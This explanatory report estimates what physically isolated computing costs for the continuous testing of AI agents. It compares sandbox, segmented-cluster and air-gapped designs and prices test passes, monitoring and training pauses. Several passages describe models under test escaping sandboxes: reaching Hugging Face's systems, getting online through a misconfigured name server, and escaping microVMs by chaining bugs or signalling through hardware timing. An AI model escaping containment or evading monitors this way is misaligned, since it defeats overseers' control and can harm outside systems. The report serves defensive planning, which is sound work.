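# What physically isolated computing costs for the continuous testing of AI agents

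## Why AI agents are tested in isolation, and how isolation is built

An agentic evaluation is a test in which an AI model pursues a task over many steps using tools such as a command line, code or a browser. Developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic run these tests on their own models, and government bodies such as the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) also run them. The tests often check whether a model can do something dangerous, for instance break into a company's network. The agent's commands run on real computers, so testers have to decide what those computers connect to. The options range from a restricted software environment on an ordinary server to a building with no outside network connection, and stricter isolation costs more. Nobody has published what the strictest option would cost at the scale of a leading laboratory, so any estimate has to draw on related cases.

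Isolation became a pressing issue in 2026, when several agents under test reached systems outside the test. In the best-known case, in July, OpenAI models broke out of an isolated environment and, according to Anthropic, got into the production systems of Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models.

### What an agent does, and why testers switch safeguards off

A language model on its own produces text. It becomes an agent when software runs it in a loop. In the loop described in *From Reactive Containment to Proactive Assurance* (2026), a study of that year's incidents, the agent observes the state of its environment, forms a plan, calls a tool, records the result and starts again. The agent acts on the world only through its tools. A run is one attempt at one task, from start to finish.

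Models sold to the public are trained to refuse some requests, and separate programs called classifiers scan the traffic and block what the rules prohibit. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) explains that the company gives cyber testers a version with these safeguards reduced, because otherwise the test would not measure capability accurately. A tester learns little from a refusal about what the model could do for someone who had found a way around the refusals, or who had stolen the model and removed them. OpenAI (2026) gives the same reason for lowering safeguards in some outside tests.

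Models still in development may also be less restrained because they may not have finished their safety training, as OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* points out. Some evaluators most want to test these models. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the testing organisation Apollo Research, argued in a post quoted in Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* that a misaligned model could do harm during training or internal tests, before any customer sees it. This is the argument for continuous evaluation, which repeats tests on successive checkpoints (saved versions of the model) throughout training and internal use.

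Cyber tests make trouble even more likely. Anthropic notes that they reward persistence and ingenuity in getting around obstacles. Testers also run them many thousands of times, so even rare behavior can appear. If an agent does something reckless in one run out of ten thousand, a rate assumed for illustration, the chance of seeing it at least once in ten thousand independent runs is 1 − (1 − 0.0001)^10,000, or about 63%.

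Telling the agent where to stop is worth doing, but it is a weak barrier. An attack that is permitted against a simulated server may be a crime against a real one, and a network connection doesn't show which kind of server is at the other end. In one of the 2026 incidents, the invented target happened to share its name with a real website. *From Reactive Containment to Proactive Assurance* argues that a sentence in the prompt constrains nothing until someone turns it into permissions and network routes that a machine enforces.

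### Containing the agent and protecting the weights

Isolation has two purposes, which discussions of AI security often confuse. The first is containment, which means keeping the agent from reaching systems outside the test. The second is weight protection, which means preventing theft of the model weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone who has the weights can run the model, with or without its safeguards. Anthropic lists weight theft and models "hacking out" of its systems as separate risks.

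A design can contain an agent without protecting the model's weights. If the agent's tools run in a sandbox, a restricted computing environment cut off to some degree from other systems, and the sandbox can connect only to the model, the agent has no route to the internet. But the weights remain on the same servers as before, which may also handle customer requests, and a thief can attack those servers without going through the sandbox.

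A security measure can also protect a model's weights without containing the agent. An earlier OpenAI proposal, reported by The Decoder, would keep weights encrypted until they reach the chip that runs the model, and only authorised chips could decrypt them. This makes the weights much harder to steal, but it doesn't restrict where the agent's commands go. An agent with a browser and an open connection could still attack a stranger's website.

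Capping the speed of a connection seriously hinders the theft of a model's weights but barely hinders an agent trying to break into other systems. *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (Guo and Tomlinson, 2026), a draft from the US standards agency NIST, mentions that some high-security data centres can cap the rate at which data enters and leaves. If the outgoing link were capped at one megabit per second, copying out a one-terabyte weights file would take about 93 days, long enough for somebody to notice. Sending out a ten-kilobyte attack program would take about a tenth of a second.

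The purposes overlap in one respect, because an agent under test might try to copy its own weights. Guo and Tomlinson count autonomous agents among a data centre's potential "insiders" for this kind of reason. Whether an agent could copy its weights depends on how close its tools are to the machines that hold them.

### The model half and the tool half

Every agentic evaluation has two halves that run on different equipment. In the model half, accelerators (chips such as GPUs) run the model to produce its next instruction. In the tool half, ordinary computers carry out that instruction, such as by executing code, opening a file or scanning a simulated network, and return the result to the model as text.

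UK AISI's *The Inspect Sandboxing Toolkit* builds on this division. Inspect, the institute's open-source testing framework, runs outside the sandbox and passes the model's commands into it. Anthropic's rules for outside testers describe a similar setup, a hardened sandbox with no internet access whose only outside connection is to the model's API, the interface through which programs send the model text and receive its replies. The access keys stay outside the sandbox, where the agent cannot read them.

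So a tester who isolates only the tool half leaves a narrow link to the model open. UK AISI says that sandboxed agents may one day use what they send back over this link to attack Inspect itself. *From Reactive Containment to Proactive Assurance* describes the general problem of an agent bypassing a secure container through a proxy with legitimate access. But the arrangement is cheap, because the tester needs some servers and a well-configured network, and uses the developer's accelerators only during a run.

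Isolating the model half as well means bringing accelerators inside the boundary, which changes the economics. Data centres normally share accelerators among many users, sometimes in fractions of a chip, to raise utilisation, the share of available accelerator time spent on useful work. This sharing is hard to reconcile with strict isolation. Guo and Tomlinson warn that a chip's memory can hold remnants of one user's data when the next user arrives, and that workloads on shared hardware can leak information through side channels, such as timing. An evaluation cluster that is meant to be separate therefore needs its own accelerators.

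Those accelerators cost money whether or not a test is running. If an accelerator costs *c* per hour and its utilisation is *u*, each useful hour costs *c*/*u*. If a cluster runs tests two days a week (again an assumed figure) and is idle for the other five, its utilisation is 2/7 and the owner pays for 3.5 hours for each useful hour. In a shared pool, other work would have filled much of the idle time. If continuous testing keeps the same cluster busy six days a week, the owner pays for about 1.17 hours for each useful hour, and most of the extra cost disappears. A developer can also keep the chips occupied by putting training and other research behind the same boundary, but then far more work is subject to the restrictions.

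Most of the cost of isolation depends on whether accelerators are reserved for isolated work. Network rules and servers for the agent's tools cost little by comparison.

### Four degrees of isolation

UK AISI's guidance classifies isolation along three axes: which tools the model may use, how well the sandbox protects the host machine, and what the sandbox can reach over a network. For analysing costs, it is more useful to classify isolation by where the boundary runs and what still crosses it, which gives four degrees, from loosest to strictest.

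| Degree | Accelerators | What remains connected |
|---|---|---|
| Container or virtual machine | Shared with other work | The model; the host machine; any network its settings allow |
| Segmented cluster | Usually shared within the organisation | Internal services such as name lookup and logging; approved network routes |
| Dedicated cluster with a transfer gate | Reserved for isolated work | The gate |
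| Air-gapped facility | Reserved, on a separate site or in separate rooms | No network; people, storage media and spare parts still go in and out |

An air-gapped facility still needs a container or virtual machine for every run, partly because leftover files, processes or credentials from one task can contaminate the next. *Specification-based Security Evaluation of Real-World Agents Tool-Calling under Long-Horizon Context Tasks* (2025) describes this risk, and its test system therefore builds a private workspace inside a disposable container for each task.

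A container has its own view of files, processes and networks but shares the host machine's kernel, the core of the operating system, so a kernel flaw can let an agent reach the host. A virtual machine has its own kernel, and the processor helps isolate it from the host. OpenAI chose microVMs, which are stripped-down virtual machines, for this reason, according to The Stack. MicroVMs provide stronger isolation than containers, but agents can still escape them. *OpenAI cuts live internet from all frontier model training* (Constantin, 2026) reports that when OpenAI had its own agents attack its defences in 2026, some escaped from microVMs by chaining several bugs together. Others passed signals between separate machines through the timing of shared hardware.

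In a segmented cluster, enforced network rules separate the test computers from others in the same buildings or on the same network. Anthropic's clusters now block all outbound traffic by default. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) sets the standard that breaking one workload or one supporting service should not by itself open a way to the internet or to other internal networks. Supporting services make this difficult because machines in a cluster need them to schedule jobs, collect logs and translate names into addresses, so the agent's machine is allowed to connect to them. In September 2026, one of OpenAI's models got online through a badly configured name server. Removing shared services closes such routes but requires running more services separately.

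A dedicated cluster with a transfer gate takes isolation furthest. Guo and Tomlinson divide an AI data centre into four zones, for computing, storage, access and management, and a dedicated cluster needs its own version of each. The management zone is easy to overlook. Each server has a small controller that lets administrators restart it or replace its firmware remotely. If those controllers can be reached from the company's general network, they provide a way into the cluster that bypasses the gate. The transfer gate is the equipment, checks and people that control what data and software enter or leave. The nearest standard component is the data transfer node in the NIST draft, a monitored and logged gateway between outside and inside storage. Its designers want it to be fast, though, and a gate for dangerous agents may need to be slow.

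An air gap removes the network connection, so data can be moved in or out only by controlled physical transfer. The NIST draft mentions air-gapping once, as a way to keep training data untainted and legally compliant, and gives no cost for it. The research organisation RAND has a five-level scheme of AI security, and the proposal for the top level, Security Level 5, applies air-gapping to a whole AI data centre.

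Each step up in isolation also removes or changes some tests. UK AISI gave agents live internet access in some 2026 tests so that they could fetch their own tools, as a human attacker would. With an air gap, testers would have to guess in advance which tools an agent might use, and UK AISI says this is hard to predict. OpenAI replaces live access with a cached copy of the web that its models can browse and search. According to Constantin, the company still said in October 2026 that full isolation was not yet possible, because tests need some outside links to run and to be monitored. A setup with those links is a segmented cluster on the scale used here.

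### Five cost items

Published figures on isolated computing come from very different sources, and their totals rarely cover the same things. They are easier to compare when sorted under five items: hardware, building, staff, data transfer and updating, and delay.

Hardware costs cover accelerators, ordinary servers, storage and network equipment, including the hours when the owner pays for them but gets no work from them. They also cover the computing used to monitor the agents. OpenAI says its monitoring uses roughly 20% as much compute as the inference (running a trained model) that it monitors, though this varies widely between workloads. A sealed cluster that does its own monitoring needs that capacity inside the boundary.

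Building costs cover the site, its power and cooling, and its physical security. A container adds nothing to these costs, and a segmented cluster adds very little. An air-gapped facility may need a separate building, or at least separate rooms with their own entry controls.

Staff includes the engineers who build the boundary and the people who operate it afterwards. The building work can be large. In 2026, Anthropic temporarily moved roughly 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, though for a wider effort than test isolation. Operators are needed for as long as the cluster runs. Guo and Tomlinson write that hardware in very large AI data centres fails daily and sometimes hourly. At an air-gapped site, nobody can log in from home to deal with these failures.

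Continuous evaluation strains data transfer and updating more than any other item. Every new checkpoint has to go in, along with new test tasks, software packages and security fixes, and the transcripts have to come out for people to read. Each transfer needs a check. In December 2022 attackers slipped a malicious component into the supply chain of PyTorch, a software framework that much of the field uses, and a process that admitted routine updates without inspection would have let it in. But holding every update for inspection leaves the cluster running older software with known flaws.

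Delay is the hardest cost to estimate. It covers research that stops while engineers rebuild systems, and results that arrive too late to affect a decision. OpenAI says that its new requirements brought "great cost and delays to frontier research" but gives no figure. Some outside testers told Axios that they now get days with a model before release, where they used to get weeks. If a tester has five days and the transfer gate takes two, 40% of the testing time is gone before the first run. Accelerators that sit idle during such a wait are counted under hardware, so delay includes only what the developer or tester loses by getting the results later.

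## What continuous testing of agents costs before isolation is added

To see what isolation adds to the bill, one first needs the price of the same tests on ordinary, connected computers. The unit to price is the full pass, which is one complete execution of a test suite on one version of a model, including repeated runs of each task. It costs

tasks × repeats × (tokens per run × price per token + sandbox + grading)

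Developers bill for model use by the token, which is a word fragment. The sandbox and grading terms are costs per run. In continuous evaluation, the developer pays the total for each checkpoint it tests.

### Pricing a full pass

*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) analysed UK AISI's results on 71 hacking exercises in which the agent proves success by retrieving a hidden string. With five runs of each exercise, a full pass takes 355 runs.

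An agentic evaluation can use far more tokens per run than a question-and-answer test, in which the model replies only once. McFadyen and colleagues put the usual budget for question-and-answer tests at 64,000 tokens for a set of expert-level academic questions and 16,000 for a medical one. An agent calls the model again at every step, and each call normally includes the whole transcript so far. Suppose each step adds 2,000 tokens and the agent takes 100 steps. The final transcript is 200,000 tokens long, but the model has processed 2,000 × (1 + 2 + … + 100) tokens, or about 10 million. Doubling the number of steps roughly quadruples that total.

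Real agents use similar amounts. In *Neurodata Without Boredom* (2026), where agents converted neuroscience datasets, typical runs took 100 to 350 steps and 5.5 to 25 million tokens. *Proof of Time* (2026) also found that token use often grew faster than the number of messages the agent could send. Testers can slow this growth by summarizing the early part of a transcript, as McFadyen and colleagues did once the transcript passed 130,000 tokens.

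Most of these tokens are input that the model has already processed, which makes them cheaper. For GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026 and has since replaced, the company charges $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens, according to Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that benchmarks models. Reading text from OpenAI's cache costs 90% less than the normal input price, and writing text to it costs 25% more. Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra* lists 1.68 billion input tokens and 54.3 million output tokens for the benchmarking company's whole set of tests. If 90% of the input comes from the cache (an assumed share), a million input tokens cost $0.90 for cached text plus $1.25 for new text, and the roughly 32,000 output tokens that go with them cost $1.62. That averages about $3.65 per million tokens, compared with about $11.25 without caching. The saving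 may be smaller in practice. Caching cut the bill for *Ask Now, Use Later* (2026), another agent benchmark, from about $3,550 to $1,730.

The sandbox usually adds little to the cost of a test. A one-hour run on a small virtual machine adds 20 cents at an assumed rate of $0.20 an hour. The sandbox costs more when the agent itself has to train models. *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026), a cost survey on Hugging Face, describes a benchmark of 75 machine-learning competitions that gives each attempt 24 hours on a GPU, or $36 at the survey's rate of $1.50 an hour. *ResearchGym* (Garikaparthi, Patwardhan and Cohan, 2026) allows 12 to 24 hours on one GPU but only $10 to $20 of model use, so the sandbox can cost more than the model. An isolated site that runs such tests needs accelerators for both the sandbox and the model.

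Grading costs almost nothing when a program can check the answer, as with a hidden string. Judging how an agent behaved costs more because another model has to read the transcript. The grading system in *Willful Disobedience* (2026) makes about nine model calls per transcript. In PaperBench, a benchmark in which agents replicate research papers, grading costs $66 per paper with a small model and the run costs $400, according to the Hugging Face survey. A stronger grader would have cost about $830 per paper, roughly twice as much as the run.

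For the 71 hacking exercises, a limit of 2.5 million tokens per run would cost at most $9 per run and about $3,200 per full pass. With a limit of 50 million tokens, the maximum rises to $183 per run and about $65,000 per full pass. Actual bills would be lower because a run ends when the agent succeeds. A developer testing its own model pays for accelerators rather than paying list prices, so they only approximate its costs.

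### What testers paid in 2026

Measured costs per run range from a few cents to hundreds of dollars. The short tool-use tasks in *DecisionBench* (2026) cost the least. In *EarlyEval*, Shi, Sun and colleagues (2026) collected the cost of a single pass over each of five longer benchmarks, mostly software tasks, which ranged from $64 to $2,270 depending on the benchmark and the model. In *Beyond Success Rate*, Kassianik, Nelson and Singer (2026) ran 39 hacking challenges three times each, with a spending cap of $2.10 per run. The costs per run in the table are the reported totals divided by the number of runs, except where the source gives them directly.

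| Test | Model and date | Cost per run | Total | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short tool-use tasks | 11 models, May 2026 | $0.07–0.21 | – | *DecisionBench* |
| 39 hacking challenges, three runs each | GPT-5.5, July 2026 | $0.36 | $42 | Kassianik and colleagues |
| The same challenges | Claude Opus 4.8, July 2026 | $0.81 | $95 | Kassianik and colleagues |
| 500 real software bugs | GPT-5.5, June 2026 | $1.52 | $760 | Shi and colleagues |
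| Nine agent benchmarks | Nine models, to April 2026 | $1.84 | $40,000 | *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* |
| 517 software bugs involving images | Claude 5, June 2026 | $4.39 | $2,270 | Shi and colleagues |
| Coding index | GPT-6 Astra at maximum effort, September 2026 | $7.09 | – | Artificial Analysis |
| Replicating 20 research papers | o1, an older model | $466 with grading | about $9,500 | *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* |

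The low hacking figures understate the cost of dangerous-capability tests because the cap was tight and the models had their safeguards on. Claude Fable 5 refused all 117 runs, which cost $1.64 in total, and GPT-5.6 Sol refused 106. With safeguards off, the same models would have worked on the tasks, and the runs would have cost far more.

The price per token is a poor predictor of the cost per run. Across four agents in *Agent Benchmarks Stop Ranking Before They Run Out of Tasks* (2026), the median cost per run ranged from $0.44 to $2.47, and the cheapest agent used the model with the highest price per token. Published costs can also be wrong. *Beyond Leaderboard Ranks* (Srinivasan and Menzies, 2026) recalculated the costs on a public leaderboard from its token logs. The typical published figure was about right, but one was 11.7 times too high, apparently because the logs had counted cached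 tokens twice.

The cost per task of frontier models has risen. In June 2026 the most expensive model on Artificial Analysis' general index, Claude Fable 5, cost $3.25 per task, and in September Claude Fable 5.1 cost $7.63. Part of that rise may come from changes in the index, since the listed cost of a single model, GPT-6 Astra, rose from $3.26 to $6.24 per task between September and November.

### Spending per run and measured ability

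A tester can make a pass cheaper by giving each run fewer tokens, but the model may then look weaker than it is. UK AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that agents solved about 8% of the tasks in its suite of hacking exercises only when given a budget of 10 million tokens or more. The institute also estimates each model's time horizon, defined here as the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that the model completes 80% of the time. For the best models, raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens raised the estimate from roughly 2 hours to 14. At the prices above, a pass costs up to $65,000 with the larger budget, compared with up to $3,200 with the smaller one.

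UK AISI found that the number of tokens an agent needs for a task grows roughly as a power of the time a person would take, with an exponent between 0.7 and 1.0. An agent uses millions of tokens on a task that takes a person an hour, and billions on one that takes a week of work. At $3.65 per million tokens, a billion-token run costs $3,650, and 355 such runs cost $1.3 million. A fixed budget therefore cuts off the longest tasks first, which are often the ones that matter most in a test for dangerous abilities.

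The bias also grows with time, because newer models gain more from extra tokens. For models released over the past year, UK AISI's trend in time horizons was about 60% steeper at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million. A developer that kept the same low token limit for a year would underestimate both its latest model and the speed of improvement.

Splitting a large budget into many short runs doesn't fully solve the problem. McFadyen and colleagues found that parallel attempts helped least on tasks where the agent works in a persistent environment, such as a command line, and these are the tasks that need a sandbox.

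More spending doesn't always raise scores, though. On the medical questions, every model levelled off within the usual budget. The Hugging Face survey cites a web-browsing test in which one agent scored 40% for $1,577 and another scored 42% for $171. Artificial Analysis reports that GPT-6 Astra's score on the general index rises from 43 at low effort to 55 at high effort, but only to 57 at maximum effort, which takes more than twice as long per task as high effort. UK AISI responds by looking for a "minimum informative budget", the point beyond which extra tokens don't help an agent solve harder tasks. Finding that point still takes at least one expensive test run, and it may be different for a new model.

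### How many runs rare behavior takes

A handful of runs per task can be enough to test a capability, because the tester wants to know whether the model can do something at all. Testing for reckless or deceptive behavior requires measuring how often the model behaves that way, which takes far more runs when the behavior is rare.

If a behavior occurs in a share *p* of runs and the runs are independent, the chance of seeing it in none of *n* runs is (1 − *p*)^*n*. This chance is 5% when *p* is about 3/*n*, since the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, so 3/*n* is the approximate 95% upper bound on the rate when *n* runs show no event. To rule out a rate above 1 in 10,000, a tester needs about 30,000 runs without the behavior. At an assumed price of $20 per run, which buys about 5.5 million tokens at the rate above, these runs would cost $600,000. They would cost about $55,000 at the leaderboard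 average of $1.84 per run, and about $5.5 million if every run used 50 million tokens.

*Bellman Language Models* (2026) gives two conditions for this rule of three. The tester must fix *n* in advance rather than stop when the result looks good, and future tasks must come from the same mix as the tested ones. The count starts again when the mix changes and, strictly speaking, with every new checkpoint, because each checkpoint is a different model. A single pass of 355 clean runs only rules out rates above about 0.85%, and a developer can't simply add up passes on successive checkpoints to get a tighter bound on the latest one.

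Even when the conditions hold, the rule of three gives an upper bound below the true rate up to one time in twenty. *What Structurally Breaks an Agent?* (2026) has an example in which the true rate was known to be 1 in 70, or 1.43%. The experiment produced no events in 256 trials, which had about a 2.5% chance of happening, and the rule of three would have put the upper bound at 1.17%.

Measuring a rare failure rate takes more runs than ruling one out. *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (2026) reports a direct count of 8 failures in 100,000 runs. By the usual formula for small counts, the true rate could still be from about 3 to 16 in 100,000. Rare failures matter because agents may be run so often. If customers start a million runs a day, an agent that misbehaves once in 10,000 runs will do so about 100 times a day. *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language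 Models* (2026) argues more generally that events nobody saw during development are likely to become prominent after release.

Importance sampling, a statistical method, can reduce the number of runs. The tester samples from an altered model that produces the behavior more often, then weights each result by how likely the original model was to produce it. Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, alter the model by changing its weights. For events rarer than 1 in 10 million, in the setting that was easiest to verify, their method averaged over 800 times the efficiency of plain sampling, counting the training of the altered model. For harmful outputs with probabilities around 1 in 10,000, they cite an earlier method that needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples.

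These savings may not carry over to agentic evaluations soon. Yang and colleagues used models of at most 2.6 billion parameters, which is tiny by current standards. The weighting also becomes less stable as outputs get longer, because small differences at each token multiply. The tester must specify the behavior in advance and have access to the model weights, which most outside evaluators lack. A copy of a frontier model tuned to misbehave more often would itself need strong containment.

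### How often the tests recur

Early safety policies tied testing to training compute. Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, in 2023, called for tests after every fourfold increase in effective compute (training compute adjusted for better algorithms) and at least every three months. OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework, from the same year, called for them after every doubling. Both companies have since rewritten these policies, but a compute rule like these can require very little testing. If a new model takes ten times the effective compute of the previous one, the doubling rule triggers about three rounds of testing along the way.

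Testing at every checkpoint, or before each internal use, takes many more test runs. Shi and colleagues say that a single development cycle for an agent may involve dozens of benchmark passes. Pythia, a family of 16 small research models, has 154 public checkpoints per model, and the Hugging Face survey quotes a warning that testing all such checkpoints can cost more than the original training. Outside evaluators see far fewer versions. UK AISI tested two checkpoints of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview in the spring of 2026. The plans it published with its token-budget results address how deeply it tests rather than how often. It now tests frontier models at several token budgets, including very large ones for the hardest tasks.

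The next table shows the cost of three assumed schedules for the 71 hacking exercises, assuming five runs of each exercise and that every run uses its full token budget.

| Schedule | Passes per year | 2.5 million tokens per run | 50 million tokens per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quarterly | 4 | $13,000 | $260,000 |
| Weekly | 52 | $170,000 | $3.4 million |
| Daily | 365 | $1.2 million | $24 million |

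These figures cover one suite, and a developer that also tests for sabotage or for help with biological weapons has to add the cost of those suites. But the figures are small for a company that trains frontier models. Frequent testing becomes expensive when the behavior is rare, because detecting it takes many runs. At $20 each, 30,000 runs a week cost about $31 million a year.

### Stopping early and testing less

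Shi and colleagues reduce the cost of each run by stopping it early. They train two small classifiers on past agents' transcripts, one to predict success and one to predict failure, and end the run when either prediction passes a confidence threshold. On the 500 software bugs, this removed 26% of steps and about a third of input tokens, and changed an agent's measured success rate by 1.1 percentage points on average. A looser threshold removed 63% of steps but changed success rates by 4.1 points. On two other benchmarks, the recommended settings removed between 18% and 25% of steps.

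The method is less reliable for agents unlike those in the training data. When the classifiers had not been trained on the software around the model, only 69% of the successes they predicted on command-line tasks were real. A new model that recovers late from a bad start, as some do in UK AISI's high-budget runs, could be wrongly predicted to fail. A more basic problem for safety tests is that the classifiers predict whether the agent will complete the task, not how it will behave along the way. An agent stuck on a hopeless task may be the most likely to try to break out of its sandbox, and early stopping would end the run before it tried.

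Running only a subset of the tasks works very well for question-and-answer tests. The Hugging Face survey reports that testers could cut the compute for one large suite by a factor of 100 to 200 and still rank models in nearly the same order. For agents, the best comparable saving is a factor of 2 to 3.5, which comes from keeping only tasks that 30% to 70% of past attempts solved. This filter drops the hardest tasks, where a new dangerous ability would first appear. It also distorts budgets. Srinivasan and Menzies found that the hardest bugs cost $4.38 per attempt and bugs of medium difficulty cost $2.59, so an estimate based on the medium ones was 20% too low.

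Small subsets also make it hard to detect change between checkpoints. If two equally good checkpoints differ on *m* tasks, the probability that all *m* favor the same one is 2 × (1/2)^*m*, which falls below the standard test's 5% threshold only when *m* is at least six. Even when every difference favors the newer checkpoint, it must therefore lead by at least six tasks to show a significant improvement, which is 12.5 percentage points on a 48-task subset. Because real checkpoints differ in both directions, Srinivasan and Menzies estimate that the true gap must be about 21 points for an 80% chance of detecting it.

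The largest saving they report comes from successive halving, in which the tester gives every candidate a few tasks, drops the weaker half and repeats. Finding a competitive agent among 34 this way cost $354, or 6.6% of the $5,400 that full testing would have cost. But the method assumes the tester knows each task's cost in advance. It also suits a buyer choosing among agents rather than a developer checking one model for danger, who has no weaker candidates to drop.

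A developer could apply the same idea over time by running a cheap subset at every checkpoint and a full pass at high budgets whenever the subset's scores jump. With weekly subset tests at a third of the $3,200 pass and four full passes at $65,000, the hacking exercises would cost about $315,000 a year instead of $3.4 million. However, the subset's scores may not jump when a full pass is needed. UK AISI is working on ways to forecast high-budget results from cheaper runs, which would make such a schedule safer. Ruling out a rare behavior would still take 30,000 runs, because the rule of three depends on the number of runs. Reaching that number by repeating fewer tasks more often would only narrow the range of situations in which the behavior could appear.

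## OpenAI: moving training and testing offline

In July 2026, OpenAI models under test escaped an internal sandbox and got into Hugging Face's systems. The company spent the next three months rebuilding the clusters where it trains and tests its models, and by October it had removed live internet access from all frontier training. OpenAI has disclosed how long some of the work stopped, how much computing its new monitoring takes and roughly how many tokens it spent attacking its own defences. It has not said what any of this cost, so a dollar figure for the rebuild has to be estimated from assumed prices.

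### What stopped, and for how long

OpenAI first stopped running frontier models in its research clusters if a run could execute code or use tools that could reach the internet. This directly affected agentic evaluation, but tests in which a model only answers questions could continue.

The halt also affected training, because much of it now resembles testing. In reinforcement learning (RL), a model attempts tasks repeatedly, and training strengthens whatever behavior scores well. If the tasks involve coding or browsing, each attempt needs a sandbox, as a test run does. If a laboratory isolated only its tests, the same model would still use the same tools without isolation during training, usually far more often than in testing.

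OpenAI restored a more limited way to run code "fairly quickly" and then went through its workloads (kinds of computing job, such as a training run or a test suite) one at a time. On August 7, during this process, the company concluded that it could not rule out a "Critical" level of hacking ability in Astra, a model it had not yet released. It then paused all internal Astra work that didn't meet stricter security requirements. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) lists isolated test environments, restricted network access and stronger encryption of the model weights among these requirements. OpenAI was therefore adding containment and weight protection at the same time, and its disclosures don't separate the costs of the two.

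| What OpenAI stopped | Start | End |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier model runs with code execution or internet-capable tools, in research clusters | Immediately after the July incident | One workload at a time |
| RL training on the latest models intended for release | After the July incident | After two weeks |
| Astra work that missed the new requirements | August 7 | One workload at a time; many still paused on August 18 |
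| The largest planned RL run | Before August 18 | August 28 |
| Training and evaluation of the most capable models | September 20 | October 1 |

These periods overlap, and none was a complete stop. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), smaller-scale work continued under stricter controls after the two-week pause, while the larger runs remained on hold.

Moving workloads individually is slow because they depend on shared services. OpenAI removed some of those services because they were potentially vulnerable, and cut back standing privileges, which are access rights that stay active even when nobody needs them. Workloads that depended on the removed services or privileges had to change before they could restart. OpenAI moved safety and alignment work first, which limited the loss of testing. Even so, "a significant number" of workloads were still waiting on August 18. By September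 1 the largest run had restarted, but OpenAI was still holding back some smaller experimental runs. Part of the delay therefore affected exploratory research, whose value is especially hard to price.

The September pause began 23 days after the largest run restarted. A model in training had got online through the misconfigured name server mentioned earlier, so the summer's rebuild had left at least one route open. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* confirmed in November that this time evaluation stopped along with training. Anyone budgeting for isolation should allow for more than one round of repairs, and for testing to stop during each.

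### The price of a pause

The hardware cost of a pause is the number of accelerators, times the hours, times the hourly price, times the share that stands idle. If 100,000 accelerators at $3 an hour all stood idle for the 11 days of the September pause, the cost would be

100,000 × 11 × 24 × $3 = $79.2 million

Only the 11-day figure comes from OpenAI. The number of accelerators and the price are assumptions, and the result is an upper bound on the cost of idle hardware for a fleet of that size. Under the same assumptions, the two-week pause would have cost up to $100.8 million.

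The true figure for hardware may be much lower, because OpenAI had other uses for its machines. On September 11, nine days before the pause, Siddiqui (2026), in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*, reported that demand for Astra had left the company so short of capacity that it had stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 ChatGPT Pro plan. Much of the computing in RL goes to running the model to produce attempts, so at least some of the hardware would also suit serving customers. Switching it over still takes work, since a research cluster has different network rules and may be in the wrong place. OpenAI could also give machines to other research, and Heath (2026), in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*, described a shift of resources towards safety during the August slowdown. If OpenAI had put three-quarters of the accelerators to equally good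 use, the cost of the September pause would fall to $19.8 million.

Lost time could push the cost well above the hardware figure. Fortune (2026) reported that Astra's release had been "delayed a certain number of weeks because everything was paused" after the July incident, and OpenAI confirmed that it had delayed parts of the model's development and release. The idle fleet in the example costs $7.2 million a day, and each day of delay to a release costs more than that if the model would have added more than $7.2 million to daily profit. A day's pause can delay a release by less than a day if engineers can use the time for other work the release needs, or by more if they need several days to restart a large run.

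The rest of the loss depends on what competitors do. According to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), an AI-assisted summary of a company post, OpenAI said that its pause hurt it competitively and that a laboratory holding back alone can lose ground. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, had already discussed a coordinated voluntary pause at a staff meeting in September, Siddiqui reported. If rivals stopped for the same 11 days, OpenAI would still pay for its idle machines but would lose little of its lead. So far, laboratories have mostly had an incentive not to pause. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) noted that in February Anthropic had withdrawn an earlier commitment to pause.

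Isolation doesn't explain all of these costs. OpenAI paused its largest run partly to gather more evidence that the model was aligned (behaving as its developers intend), and it would have needed that evidence even on a fully isolated cluster. The pauses also gave it time to extend its monitoring. The $79.2 million is better read as the cost of stopping a large fleet for 11 days, whatever the reason.

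That price also affects how fast tests need to be. While the largest run was on hold, OpenAI carried out smaller-scale training and evaluations to decide whether it could proceed. When training waits for test results, a transfer gate that adds a day to a full pass of the hacking exercises can cost far more than the pass itself. The pass costs $65,000 in tokens, and a day of the assumed fleet costs about 110 times as much.

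Such waits may become routine. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September during the second pause, argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier RL run. If four reviews a year each held up the assumed fleet for two days, they would cost up to $57.6 million. A developer could avoid most of this cost by letting training continue during the review, but the model would then keep acting in its sandboxes before anyone had finished checking it.

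### Monitoring and attacks on the new boundary

OpenAI's new monitoring works in stages. Small classifiers read the model's internal activity at every token it produces. They pass anything suspicious to automated investigators, which use more computing and examine the agent's tool calls, its available reasoning and the sequence of events. OpenAI requires this monitoring for all RL training and evaluations with tools of models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. For Astra, it extended the requirement to every use with tools.

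Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* treats the monitoring overhead of roughly 20% as an addition to the inference being monitored, so 100 accelerators running agents need another 20 for monitoring. If the cluster can't grow, monitoring takes one-sixth of its capacity away from testing. With monitoring, the $65,000 pass would cost $78,000, and the programme of 30,000 runs a week priced earlier would cost about $37 million a year instead of about $31 million.

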